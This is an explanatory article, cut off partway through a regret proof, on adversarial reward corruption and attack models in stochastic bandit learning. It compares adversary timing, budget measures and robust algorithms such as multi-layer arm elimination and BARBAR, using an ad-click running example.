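# Corruption and attack models in bandit learning: what an adversary gains by seeing the learner's choice

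## What is a bandit problem, and how can false rewards mislead a learner?

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward, but never finds out what reward the other options would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines faces the same kind of problem when deciding which to play next. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), the original motivation was clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works. Online advertising is now a standard application.

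Most bandit theory assumes that the rewards the learner sees are genuine. Corruption and attack models instead let an adversary with a limited budget falsify some of them. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses "corruption" for an adversary that must commit to its changes before the learner chooses, and "attack" for one that sees the choice first. Both models build on the ordinary bandit problem and a few standard algorithms.

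### The protocol and regret

Suppose an advertising platform has one slot on a web page and K ads that could fill it. Each ad is an arm, each page view is a round, and the number of rounds, T, is the horizon. In each round, the platform shows one ad and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The average of an arm's distribution is its mean reward, which for an ad is the probability of a click.

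Suppose visitors click on ad A 50 per cent of the time and on ad B 40 per cent of the time. (Real click rates are far lower.) The gap of B, written Δ, is the difference between the two means, 0.1. The platform doesn't know these rates. If it showed each ad ten times and then chose the one with more clicks, it would choose B about one time in four. If it kept testing both ads equally, it would waste half its page views on the worse one. Every bandit algorithm compromises between exploring the arms and exploiting what it has learned.

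Regret measures how good the compromise is. Write μ* for the best mean reward and μ(a_t) for the mean reward of the arm chosen in round t. Then

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

Equivalently, regret is the sum, over all arms, of the arm's gap times the number of times the learner plays it. A platform that shows B on 3,000 page views has a regret of 300 clicks.

The literature defines regret in several ways. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi define it as the difference between the rewards of the single arm that turned out best in hindsight and the rewards the learner collected. The average of this difference is the expected regret. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the arm that is best on average, and for random rewards it is the average of R(T) above. It is preferable because a benchmark chosen in hindsight includes random fluctuations in the rewards. The click total of an ad like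 A, for example, has a standard deviation of 500 over a million page views, whatever the learner does. Because of such fluctuations, expected regret cannot in general grow more slowly than √T, while pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as log T. Papers on corrupted bandits often call pseudo-regret simply "regret".

How regret grows with the horizon T matters most. For T = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm of T is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. With ten times as many page views, the logarithm rises to about 16 and the square root to about 3,160. Actual regret bounds multiply these figures by constants and by factors for the gaps and the number of arms, but the growth rates decide the outcome in the long run. Under logarithmic or square-root regret, the average loss per page view shrinks towards zero. A learner with linear regret has failed, because its average loss doesn't shrink. For example,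 a platform that always shows B loses 100,000 clicks in a million page views and a million clicks in ten million.

### UCB, arm elimination and EXP3

UCB (upper confidence bound) follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses as a template for a family of algorithms. For each arm, the learner adds a confidence radius, √(2 log T / n), to the average reward so far, where n is the number of times it has played the arm. The sum is an optimistic estimate of the arm's true mean, which very probably doesn't exceed it. The learner plays the arm with the highest sum. An arm can have a high sum because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to play it.

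As long as every true mean lies within its radius, A's optimistic estimate is at least 0.5, and B's is at most 0.4 plus twice B's radius. The platform can show B only when B's optimistic estimate is at least as high as A's, so twice B's radius must be at least 0.1. After 8 log T / Δ² showings, or about 11,000 in a million page views, the radius is too small for that. The regret is then about 1,100 clicks. In general, each inferior arm adds regret on the order of log T / Δ. This grows as the gap shrinks, but Slivkins also proves a bound of order √(KT log T) that holds whatever the gaps are.

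Arm elimination uses the same radii to decide which arms to drop. The learner plays all the arms in rotation and computes a confidence interval that extends one radius above and below each arm's average. Once one arm's whole interval lies below another's, the learner permanently drops the lower arm. If the observed averages of A and B exactly equaled their true values, the intervals would separate after about 11,000 showings of each ad. Arm elimination's guarantees are of the same order as UCB's.

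EXP3 comes from a harsher setting. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round as he pleases. There are no fixed means to estimate, so confidence intervals have no meaning. EXP3 instead keeps a probability for each arm and draws its choice by lot. After each round it does two things:

1. It estimates the loss of every arm, where loss is 1 minus reward. The arm it played gets the observed loss divided by the probability of having played it, and all other arms get zero. This is importance weighting. If an ad had a 10 per cent chance of appearing and nobody clicked, the estimate is a loss of 10. One time in ten the estimate is 10 and otherwise it is 0, so on average it is the true loss of 1.
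2. It adds these estimates to a running total L for each arm and sets the new probabilities in proportion to exp(−ηL), where η is a small learning rate. These are the exponential weights.

For two ads and a million page views, the recommended η is about 0.0008. If an ad that had a 50 per cent chance of appearing is shown and not clicked, its weight falls by less than 0.2 per cent, so no single observation has much effect.

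The estimates become erratic when an ad's probability gets close to zero, because the learner then divides by a tiny number. The original version of EXP3 therefore chooses uniformly at random a small fraction of the time. This fraction, the mixing rate, is at most of order 1/√T so that it doesn't add to the regret. With a mixing rate of 0.001 and two ads, each ad has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being shown on every page view. This minimum exploration rate holds however bad an ad's past results are.

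Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the pseudo-regret of EXP3 (in the version without mixing) is at most √(2TK log K) for any sequence of rewards. For the two ads, that is about 1,700 clicks in a million page views, not much worse than UCB's 1,100. In ten million page views, it is about 5,300 against UCB's 1,300. The difference grows because the EXP3 bound holds without any assumption about where the rewards come from.

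Only EXP3 randomises its choices among these three algorithms. UCB and arm elimination compute the next choice from the record of past choices and rewards, so anyone who has that record and knows the algorithm can work out which ad comes next.

### How a few early false rewards remove the best arm

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) use click fraud as the motivating example in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. A bot repeatedly runs searches that trigger an ad but never clicks on it, so the ad seems unpopular and a competitor's ad takes its place. They observe that UCB and arm elimination base most of their decisions on a short initial phase. An adversary that falsifies the first O(log T) rounds can make arm elimination discard the best arm. Because the learner never plays that arm again, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

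In the running example, suppose the adversary turns every click on A into a non-click and leaves B alone. A's average is then 0 and B's is about 0.4. The intervals separate once their radii add up to less than 0.4, which happens after about 690 showings of each ad. Roughly half of A's 690 showings would have drawn no click anyway, so the adversary has altered about 345 rewards. The platform drops A, shows B for the rest of the million page views, and loses nearly 100,000 clicks. Over a billion page views, the adversary would need only about 520 alterations, and the platform would lose nearly 100 million clicks.

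UCB can be misled with even fewer altered clicks, because it stops showing an ad as soon as the ad's optimistic estimate falls below a rival's, without waiting for the intervals to separate. When every recorded result for A is zero, A's optimistic estimate equals the radius, which falls below 0.4 after about 173 showings, so about 86 altered clicks are enough. Because the radius given above contains log T, A's estimate then stays fixed below B's and the platform never shows A again.

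Many versions of UCB use log t in place of log T, where t is the current round. These behave a little better because the radius of a neglected arm slowly grows until the arm is played again. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) proves that, for any rewards between 0 and 1 and any sufficiently large t, UCB plays every arm at least log(t/2) times in the first t rounds. This is a weak safeguard, since it amounts to only 13 plays by round 1,000,000. In the example, A would return each time the total number of page views had grown by about 8 per cent, and an adversary would have to falsify those showings too to keep it away. The whole attack would still involve only about 170 showings.

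The same theorem shows that UCB's regret remains sublinear if the total alteration grows more slowly than log T, so an adversary needs a budget of at least order log T to prevent sublinear regret. *CRIMED* (2023) cites a line of work in which the number of falsified observations is logarithmic "or even lower". This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If false rewards can be any size, a single one can lower an average as much as many small ones would.

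Simulations show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), UCB played the worse of two arms 156 times in ten million rounds without an attack, and in all but two rounds under attack. The attacker made a large change to the rewards near the start and only small changes afterwards, because the first change kept the better arm's average low for many rounds. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested UCB and Thompson sampling with five arms over 5,000 rounds, and the regret of both rose quickly under attack. Thompson sampling chooses randomly, by drawing a plausible mean for each arm from its current beliefs and playing the arm with the highest draw. This randomness is not enough to protect it, because once its beliefs have settled on the wrong arm, its draws will mostly favour that arm too.

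Lykouris and colleagues note that these manipulations do not defeat EXP3, but that it also does not take advantage of most rewards being genuine. However, EXP3's guarantee counts the false rewards as if they were real.

### Clean rewards and altered rewards

When some rewards are false, regret, the learner's shortfall against the best arm, can be measured in the altered rewards the learner observes or in the clean rewards from before the adversary changed them. Lykouris and colleagues define regret in altered rewards and treat the clean version as an extension. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use clean mean rewards as their main measure. The choice often matters little. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that the two measures differ by at most on the order of the total alteration,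 and its own regret bounds already contain a larger term.

Whether losses are measured in altered or clean rewards matters a great deal when the adversary alters many rewards. Gupta and colleagues give an example that can be applied to the two ads. Suppose visitors always click on A and never on B, and in each round the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two results if it lands heads. Each ad then appears to get a click half the time, so no algorithm can tell them apart. If the platform shows each ad half the time, it records about half a million clicks, the same as if it had always shown A, so it has lost nothing in altered rewards. But it has lost half a million real clicks, which is its loss in clean rewards. EXP3 keeps its √T guarantee here only because false gains in the swapped rounds cancel real losses in the others.

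When the corruption is fraud, the clean score is the natural one to use. A platform wants to know which ad real people click on, and a bot's clicks are worth nothing to it. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for click fraud and fake reviews, but it doesn't apply to every kind of corruption. Lykouris and colleagues also mention a restaurant that is temporarily less attractive because of construction next door. Diners really experience that altered reward, so it seems right to count it.

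When regret is measured in clean rewards, it must grow at least in proportion to the amount of corruption, even for a learner that knows the adversary's budget in advance. In the coin-tossing example, the adversary could stop after the first 2,000 page views. By then it would have altered about 1,000 rounds, and the learner would have lost about 1,000 genuine clicks with no way to avoid it.

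## How do the two models differ in timing and in counting the budget?

The calculations for arm elimination and UCB assumed that the adversary could falsify results for ad A in exactly the rounds when the platform showed it. Whether an adversary can do this depends on the order of moves within a round, which differs between the corruption model and the attack model.

### The order of moves within a round

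Lykouris and colleagues set out each round of the corruption model in four steps:

1. The learner picks a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a clean reward for every arm, including the arms that the learner won't play.
3. The adversary sees all these clean rewards, along with everything that happened in earlier rounds, and sets an altered reward between 0 and 1 for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and observes that arm's altered reward.

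The adversary also knows the probabilities from step 1. Suppose the platform will show A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the next visitor would click on A but not on B. The adversary knows all of this when it makes its changes, but it doesn't know whether the current draw picks A or B. It can also react to every past choice, which is why Lykouris and colleagues call it adaptive.

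The attack model, as *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* states it, begins with the learner's choice:

1. The learner plays an arm.
2. The environment draws a clean reward for that arm.
3. The adversary sees the arm and its clean reward.
4. The adversary chooses an altered reward.
5. The learner observes only the altered reward.

The attacker in the attack model never learns how visitors would have responded to the ads the platform didn't show. The adversary in the corruption model does, so it can estimate every arm's mean reward from complete records. This helps if it doesn't know the means at the start. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* assumes that its attacker doesn't know them. Neither adversary can foresee the learner's future draws.

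### Weak, medium and strong adversaries

The names for these adversaries conflict. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* adopts the three terms that computer scientists use in studying online algorithms, which must act before they know the next input. A weak or oblivious adversary can't react to anything the learner's random draws produce. A medium adversary reacts to past rounds but moves before the learner's current choice, and a strong adversary moves after it.

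Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare only two adversaries and call the one from the corruption model weak. Di and Gu (2026) use the term the same way in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. A "weak adversary" therefore reacts to the learner's past choices in some papers and ignores them in others. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls an attacker that responds to the current choice "fully adaptive", whereas the "adaptive" adversary of Lykouris and colleagues can't respond to that choice.

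| What the adversary can react to | Three-way naming | Two-way naming | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the learner's choices | weak, oblivious | no separate name | special case of the corruption model |
| Past choices only | medium | weak | corruption model |
| Past choices and the current one | strong | strong | attack model |

A paper's title also doesn't reliably show which model it uses. Di and Gu credit a 2022 paper by He and colleagues with a guarantee against a strong adversary, although its title contains the phrase "adversarial corruptions". The letter C doesn't identify the model either, because Lykouris and colleagues use it for the budget of the corruption model and *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses it for the budget of the attack model.

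### What counts towards the budget

Write r_t(a) for the clean reward of arm a in round t, r̃_t(a) for its altered reward, and a_t for the arm that the learner plays. The corruption budget takes the largest change to any arm in each round and adds these up over all rounds:

C∞ = Σ_t max_a |r̃_t(a) − r_t(a)|.

The attack budget adds up only the changes to the arms that the learner played:

C = Σ_t |r̃_t(a_t) − r_t(a_t)|.

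C never exceeds C∞. In each round, C adds the change to the arm the learner plays and C∞ adds the largest change to any arm, so the amount added to C is never larger than the amount added to C∞.

A guarantee for the attack model therefore also covers the corruption model. If an algorithm's regret stays below some increasing function of C whatever an attacker does, it stays below the same function of C∞ when the adversary must commit first. The reverse doesn't hold, because C can be small when C∞ is very large, so an algorithm with a good guarantee in terms of C∞ may have a poor one in terms of C.

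C∞ counts only the largest change in each round, not the sum of the changes across arms, so an adversary that lowers one arm's reward by 0.5 can also change every other arm's reward by up to 0.5 in that round without using more of its budget.

Papers on attacks also measure the budget in other ways. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* distinguishes the number of attacks (rounds in which the observed reward is false) from the amount of contamination, C. For clicks the two are equal, because a false result always differs from the true one by 1. For rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1, the amount of contamination is at most the number of attacks.

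*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* also considers an attacker that falsifies the contexts, which are the descriptions of the arms that the learner reads before it chooses. For this attacker, the amount counted against the budget in each round is the sum of the changes to all the arms' descriptions. This makes sense because the learner reads every description but sees only one arm's reward.

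### A table of planned changes

Liu and colleagues show that the two models have a single difference, which can be described either by when the changes are made or by how they are counted. Their paper concerns linear bandits, where each arm's mean reward depends on known features of the arm, but this argument works for any set of arms.

An attacker chooses its change to the reward by a rule based on the history and the arm the learner has drawn. It could instead apply this rule to every arm before the draw, record the results in a table, and then make the change listed for the arm the learner draws. The learner would observe the same rewards, so the attack would do the same damage. The attacker therefore loses nothing by committing in advance, provided that only the change listed for the drawn arm counts against its budget.

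The attacker's rule may also depend on the clean reward. For example, the attacker might delete a click on A if there is one and otherwise do nothing. The adversary in the corruption model can reproduce this rule because it sees every arm's clean reward before it commits. It fills in −1 for A if the visitor would click on A, and 0 if not.

The conversion also works in the other direction, since an adversary with a finished table can wait for the draw and then apply the entry for the drawn arm. For the corruption model, Liu and colleagues describe an adversary that sets a ceiling before the draw and may then change the drawn arm's reward by at most that amount. The full ceiling counts against the budget whichever arm the learner draws, which amounts to writing a table and counting its largest entry.

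Four page views with the two ads illustrate the accounting. A planned change of −1 deletes a click and +1 invents one.

| Page view | Plan for A | Plan for B | Ad shown | Cost under C∞ | Cost under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 2 |

The platform records the same clicks whichever column we use to count the budget. The attacker uses no budget on its plans for page views 2 and 4, because they never took effect.

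A paper can therefore describe the attack model even if its adversary fixes the changes in advance, as long as the budget counts only the arms played. In Liu and colleagues' formal set-up, for example, the adversary always moves before the learner, and they prove some regret bounds in terms of C and others in terms of C∞.

C falls furthest below C∞ for arms that the learner seldom plays. Suppose a learner plays an arm with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary lowers that arm's reward by 0.5 throughout. The largest change in every round is 0.5, so C∞ is 5,000. The learner plays the arm about 100 times, so C is about 50. The number of plays will usually lie between 80 and 120, which puts C between 40 and 60. If the learner played the arm with probability 0.99, C∞ would still be 5,000, but C would be about 4,950. In general, when the adversary makes the same change to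 a single arm in every round, C is on average C∞ times the probability of playing that arm.

With a budget of 50, an adversary that must commit before seeing the learner's choice could lower the arm's reward by 0.5 in only 100 rounds. The learner would play the arm about once in those rounds, so the adversary would falsify about one observation. With the same budget, the attacker, which sees the choice first, falsifies about 100. Di and Gu describe how the attacker does nothing in most rounds and uses its budget only when the learner plays a rarely sampled arm.

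An adversary that changes all arms by the same amount uses no less of its budget by waiting to see the learner's choice. The coin-tossing adversary that swapped the results of A and B changed both by 1, so each swap used 1 unit of budget under either way of counting.

Papers on linear bandits use other measures, which Liu and colleagues put in order. One is T times the largest change to any arm. It suits a learner whose model of the rewards is slightly wrong in every round, but it counts a single large error as if it occurred in every round. Another, C_sq, is the square root of T times the sum of the squared changes to the arms played. For the arm with probability 0.01, C_sq is about √(10,000 × 100 × 0.25) = 500, which lies between C and C∞. But C_sq isn't always below C∞. If the adversary made one change of 0.5 in the 10,000 rounds, to an arm that the learner then played, C and C∞ would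 both be 0.5 and C_sq would be 50.

### Learners whose next choice is predictable

The attacker uses less budget than the adversary in the corruption model only because it doesn't have to corrupt table entries that the learner might have used but didn't. A deterministic learner puts all its probability on one arm, so the adversary in the corruption model already knows the next arm after step 1, and the attacker loses this advantage.

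Lykouris and colleagues explain that refined versions of UCB remain vulnerable because the adversary can corrupt the best arm whenever the learner is about to select it. Liu and colleagues use this observation in a proof. Before each round, the adversary works out which arm a deterministic learner will play next and sets the planned changes for all other arms to zero. The largest change in the round is then the change to the arm played, so C∞ equals C. A committed adversary can therefore do as much damage to a deterministic learner as an attacker with the same budget, and no deterministic algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee in terms of C∞ than in terms of C.

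In the running example, arm elimination dropped ad A after about 345 altered rewards. This figure holds in both models because the platform shows the two ads in rotation, so a committed adversary knows which page views will go to B and doesn't alter their rewards. The figure of about 86 altered clicks against UCB also holds in both models.

Liu and colleagues point out that some earlier algorithms for linear bandits specify only how many times to play each arm within a block of rounds. A programmer can accidentally make such an algorithm deterministic by running these plays in a fixed order, which lets the adversary predict them. The algorithm by Liu and colleagues instead draws an arm at random in every round.

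Because these learners are predictable, a committed adversary doesn't always have to corrupt the best arm in every round to ruin them, even though it doesn't know the next arm. Against arm elimination, it can stop after about 1,380 of a million page views, because the platform never shows A again. An attacker that lowers the best arm's reward whenever the learner plays it may be able to ruin the learner with a budget that grows only as log T. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives a common account of how the models differ, but is wrong to claim in general that a committed adversary must corrupt the best arm in all T rounds to achieve the same effect.

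The claim can still be false when the learner randomises. Suppose the platform tosses a coin to decide which ad to show until the confidence intervals separate, then permanently drops the ad that appears worse. The adversary can no longer tell which page views will go to A, so it must plan to delete every click that A would receive if shown. This raises the budget it needs from about 345 to about 690, which is still less than 0.1 per cent of the page views.

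*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) describes an attack by an adversary that sees nothing the learner does, not even the past choices that the corruption model lets it see. The adversary can still make the algorithms the paper analyses play an arm of its choosing in all but a vanishing share of rounds, using a number of corruptions that grows more slowly than T.

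A weaker version of the claim is true of some algorithms designed for the corruption model, such as BARBAR, which keeps sampling arms that look bad. A committed adversary needs a budget that grows in proportion to T to inflict linear regret on these algorithms, but it needn't alter every round. It could lower A's apparent click rate from 50 to 40 per cent, level with B's, by deleting one in five of the clicks that A would receive, which takes about 100,000 alterations in a million page views.

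### Which model fits click fraud and fake reviews?

Papers on attacks use the same examples as papers on corruption. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, for instance, motivates its study of reward attacks with fake product reviews and malware-based click fraud. Which model fits each example depends on how the fraud works.

The click-fraud bot that Lykouris and colleagues describe acts after the ad is on the page, so it can see the ad before deciding whether to click. If it withholds clicks from ad A but treats ad B differently, it is an attacker.

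A bot that never clicks has in effect committed to its behaviour before seeing the ad, because it does the same thing whichever ad is shown. Its attack budget, C, is also only a little smaller than C∞. For each bot search, C∞ rises by 1 if a real visitor would have clicked on at least one of the two ads, which happens 70 per cent of the time if clicks on A and B are independent. C rises by 1 if the visitor would have clicked on the ad shown, which happens 40 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on the ad.

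Such a bot is also a poor way to promote a competitor. If it accounted for half of all searches, A's recorded click rate would fall from 50 to 25 per cent and B's from 40 to 20. A would still be ahead, though the platform would need more page views to detect it. To put B ahead, the bot would have to treat the two ads differently.

In the attack model, an attacker can leave a reward unchanged without using any of its budget, but a bot that has run a search can't abstain, because the platform records anything other than a click as a non-click. To avoid distorting B's record, the bot would have to click on B as often as real visitors do. Both models also assume that every false result replaces a genuine one, but the bot's search creates a page view that wouldn't otherwise exist.

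Malware on a real person's computer is a closer match for the attack model. It can detect which ad the platform has served and fake a click only when a particular ad appears. Someone who tampers with the platform's click records also knows which ad was served, since each record has to identify the ad. The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* also alters each reward before it reaches the learner. That paper's example is a news site, where such an attacker could ensure that readers with particular political views always see particular articles.

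Fake reviews can fit either model. Suppose a restaurant owner opens accounts on a recommendation platform and posts a bad review only when the platform suggests a rival. This owner fits the attack model because they act after seeing the platform's choice. Another owner might pay in advance for a month of bad reviews of the rival, whatever the platform recommends. This owner fits the corruption model because they commit before the platform chooses. The corruption budget counts even the days when the platform sends nobody to the rival, which the attack budget leaves out.

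The corruption model also suits disturbances that nobody intends. Besides construction next to a restaurant, Lykouris and colleagues mention sudden spikes in internet searches and errors in economic data, none of which is a response to the learner's latest choice. Such disturbances often affect only one arm, so the paper also defines a separate budget, C(a), for each arm a. This budget adds up the changes to that arm over all rounds, whether or not the learner plays it. In the refined regret bound, the loss from playing an inferior arm depends only on the corruption of that arm and of the best arm. Construction next to a mediocre restaurant therefore doesn't worsen the bound on the platform's losses from recommending other restaurants.

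## Why does random choice protect a learner when the adversary must commit first?

When the adversary fixes its changes before the learner draws an arm, it can't save them for the draws where they would do the most harm. If the learner gathers certain data in only a random tenth of the rounds, on average only a tenth of the corruption reaches those data. Every algorithm in this section relies on this, and their regret bounds differ mainly in how much damage each unit of the budget C∞ can do.

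### Subsampling and the multi-layer race

Lykouris and colleagues combine several copies of arm elimination. In their simplest version, the learner knows C∞ and runs two copies, one slow and one fast. In each round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy computes its averages only from the rounds in which the learner used it. A change of 1 therefore adds at most 1/C∞, on average, to the corruption in the slow copy's data, and the whole budget of C∞ adds at most 1. The total may be higher by chance, but with probability 1 − δ it stays below ln(1/δ) + 3, which slightly wider confidence intervals can absorb.

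If all rewards are genuine, the fast copy soon finds the best arm, and the learner loses little by occasionally using the slow one. If some rewards are false, the fast copy may drop the best arm. The slow copy corrects this mistake. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the learner removes that arm from the fast copy too, and if the fast copy then has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still has.

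A learner that doesn't know C∞ runs about log₂ T copies, or layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Whatever the budget is, some layer is slow enough, meaning used rarely enough, to receive only about one unit of it. An arm that drops out of one layer also drops out of all faster layers, which Lykouris and colleagues call global elimination. They describe the algorithm as a race in which the fast layers finish first and determine most of the early choices, and the slow layers later confirm or override them.

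In the two-ad example, suppose the adversary has a budget of 1,000 over a billion page views. The platform uses layer 10 once in 1,024 page views, so that layer receives about one unit of corruption and will almost certainly keep ad A. With the confidence radius used so far, it must show each ad about 16,600 times before it drops B, which takes about 34 million page views. Until then, the proof cannot rule out that all faster layers have dropped A. The platform could therefore lose 3.4 million clicks, which is still far fewer than the nearly 100 million it would lose with ordinary arm elimination.

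The budget therefore multiplies the time that a layer needs to tell the arms apart. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ_i [K·C∞·log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ_i,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The additional factor K arises because a slow layer rotates through all K arms, while a fast layer that has gone wrong may play the same bad arm every time. The bound holds for regret in altered rewards and, since the two measures differ by at most order C∞, in clean rewards as well.

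Subsampling works only if the adversary commits before the learner draws the layer. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same race to choose ranked lists of items, but its attacker sees the recommended list before altering the feedback. The list can reveal the layer, because an item that the fast layer has dropped will usually appear only when a slower layer is in use. The subsampling argument therefore doesn't directly cover this protocol.

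### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replaced the layers with a single algorithm, BARBAR, and made the cost of corruption an added term instead of a multiplier. The name is short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". BARBAR divides the rounds into epochs and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, which starts at 1. In epoch m it does the following:

1. It sets n_i = λ/Δ̂_i² for each arm i, where Δ̂_i is the estimated gap from the previous epoch and λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂T/δ).
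2. It adds up the n_i to get the epoch's length, N_m. In every round of the epoch it draws arm i with probability n_i/N_m, so n_i is the expected number of plays.
3. At the end of the epoch it divides the total reward from arm i by n_i. The result, r_i, is its estimate of the arm's mean.
4. It takes the largest value of r_i − Δ̂_i/16 as a cautious estimate of the best mean. The new estimated gap of arm i is this value minus r_i, or 2^−m if that is larger.

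The table shows the expected showings of the two ads if nobody corrupts the rewards and every average equals the true mean.

| Epoch | Showings of A | Showings of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | λ | 50% |
| 2 | 4λ | 4λ | 50% |
| 3 | 16λ | 16λ | 50% |
| 4 | 64λ | 64λ | 50% |
| 5 | 256λ | 118λ | 32% |
| 6 | 1,024λ | 108λ | 10% |
| 7 | 4,096λ | 104λ | 2.5% |

The learner eventually shows B about λ/0.1² = 100λ times per epoch, while the number of times it shows A quadruples with each epoch. Each later epoch therefore adds about the same regret, and the number of epochs grows only as log T.

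BARBAR's constants are large. For a million page views and a failure probability δ of 1 per cent, λ is about 10,600, so the first four epochs would take 1.8 million page views. BARBAR would show both ads equally often for all million page views and lose 50,000 clicks, compared with about 1,100 for UCB. Its guarantee describes how regret grows over very long horizons.

BARBAR never permanently drops an arm. Since an estimated gap can hardly exceed 1, each arm gets about λ plays or more in every epoch, however bad it looks. Suppose the adversary deletes every click that A would receive in epoch 6. A's average falls to 0 and its estimated gap rises to about 0.39, so in epoch 7 BARBAR shows A only about 6λ times and B 4,096λ times. But the adversary doesn't corrupt the clicks from those 6λ showings, so A's average returns to 0.5. In epoch 8 BARBAR shows A about 16,000λ times and B about 180λ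 times. The adversary has used about 570λ units of budget, and the platform has lost about 410λ clicks as a result.

Recovery is this quick because BARBAR discards the data from epoch 6. If it averaged over all epochs, the 1,024λ false results would outweigh the 6λ new ones, and A's average would stay near 0.13. Gupta and colleagues use the same principle in a simpler case, where the learner knows that all the corruption comes at the start but not how long it lasts. Ordinary arm elimination then works if the learner restarts it from scratch each time the number of rounds doubles.

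### Why the error in an estimate is about C_m/N_m

The proof depends on how far false rewards can move an arm's average within one epoch. Fix an arm i and let q = n_i/N_m be its probability in every round of the epoch. Write c_t for the change that the adversary plans for this arm in round t, and let Y_t be 1 if the learner draws the arm in that round and 0 if not. The learner observes the change only when Y_t = 1, so the false part of the arm's estimate is

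(1/n_i) Σ Y_t c_t = (q/n_i) Σ c_t + (1/n_i) Σ (Y_t − q) c_t.

Since q/n_i = 1/N_m, the term with Σ c_t is the average planned change per round. Let C_m be the largest total of absolute planned changes to any one arm in epoch m. The average is then at most C_m/N_m.

Commitment matters for the term with Y_t − q. The adversary fixes c_t before the draw, and Y_t is 1 with probability q regardless of c_t. Given everything that happened before the draw, the average of (Y_t − q)·c_t is therefore q·c_t − q·c_t = 0. This step fails if the attacker sees Y_t before choosing c_t, because c_t can then depend on Y_t.

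Mean-zero terms can still add up to something large by chance. Because the adversary reacts to past draws, the terms aren't independent, and Gupta and colleagues use a version of Freedman's inequality, which covers sums whose next term has mean zero given the past. The variance of each term is at most q·|c_t|, so a rarely played arm also has little variance. With probability at least 1 − β,

|r_i − μ_i| ≤ 2C_m/N_m + √(4 ln(4/β)/n_i).

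The square root is ordinary sampling error, and the choice of λ makes it equal to Δ̂_i/16.

The corruption term doesn't depend on q, the learner's probability of drawing the arm. Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds and the adversary plans to lower an arm's reward by 1 in 1,000 of them. If the learner draws the arm with probability 0.99, about 990 of its 99,000 observations are false. If it draws the arm with probability 0.01, about 10 of its 1,000 observations are false. The estimate is off by about 0.01 in both cases, so an arm that looks bad is no easier to misrepresent than one that looks good.

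The same calculation explains why early corruption doesn't ruin BARBAR. The roughly 690 deletions that defeated the coin-tossing version of arm elimination all fall within BARBAR's first epoch, which lasts about 21,200 page views. They lower A's estimate by about 690/21,200, from 0.50 to 0.47. A still looks better than B, and BARBAR shows both ads equally in the next epoch anyway.

### From estimation error to regret

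Corruption in one epoch also has after-effects. By distorting an arm's estimated gap, it changes how often the learner plays the arm in the next epoch and therefore how precise the next estimate is. Gupta and colleagues collect these effects in a discounted sum,

ρ_m = Σ_{s≤m} 2C_s / (8^(m−s) N_s),

and prove that arm i's estimated gap after epoch m lies between Δ_i/2 − 3ρ_m − (3/4)·2^−m and 2(Δ_i + 2^−m + ρ_m). The expected regret from arm i in epoch m is Δ_i·n_i, and there are three cases:

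- In early epochs, when Δ_i is at most 4·2^−m, the lower limit on estimated gaps restricts every arm to λ·4^(m−1) plays. The regret is at most 4λ/Δ_i.
- In later epochs with ρ_{m−1} < Δ_i/32, the estimated gap is at least a constant fraction of the true one. The regret is again of order λ/Δ_i.
- In later epochs with more corruption, the learner may play arm i up to λ·4^(m−1) times. But then Δ_i is at most 32ρ_{m−1}, so the regret is at most 8λ·ρ_{m−1}·4^m.

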